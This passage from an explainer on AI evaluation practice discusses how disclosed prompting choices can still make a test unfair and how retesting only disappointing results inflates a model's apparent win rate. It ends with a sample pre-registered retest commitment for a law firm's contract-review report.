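Even complete disclosure doesn't make a test fair. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that their audit could record whether authors described their prompting strategy, but not whether the strategy was good. A team could fully document a bad prompt, a tiny token budget and a weak model, though readers could at least see these choices and try better ones.

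### Retesting only unwelcome results

Repeating only the tests with disappointing results can make a model look better than it is. Suppose two models are equally good, so each has a 50% chance of winning a comparison. If supporters of one model repeat the test once whenever it loses, and report only the latest result, their model will appear to win 75% of the time. If they repeat it up to twice, their model will appear to win 87.5% of the time. Critics can make AI look worse by repeating only the tests it passed.

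This is a reason to set the retest rule before seeing the first result, and to apply it to good and bad results alike. Authors should also keep the earlier results in view when they add a new one. The law firm could add this to its report:

> We will rerun all 100 contracts, with the same prompt and marking, when the leading public model scores at least 5 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the leader in March 2026. We will test that model alongside claude-sonnet-4-6, if it is still available, and publish the results whether or not they agree with these.
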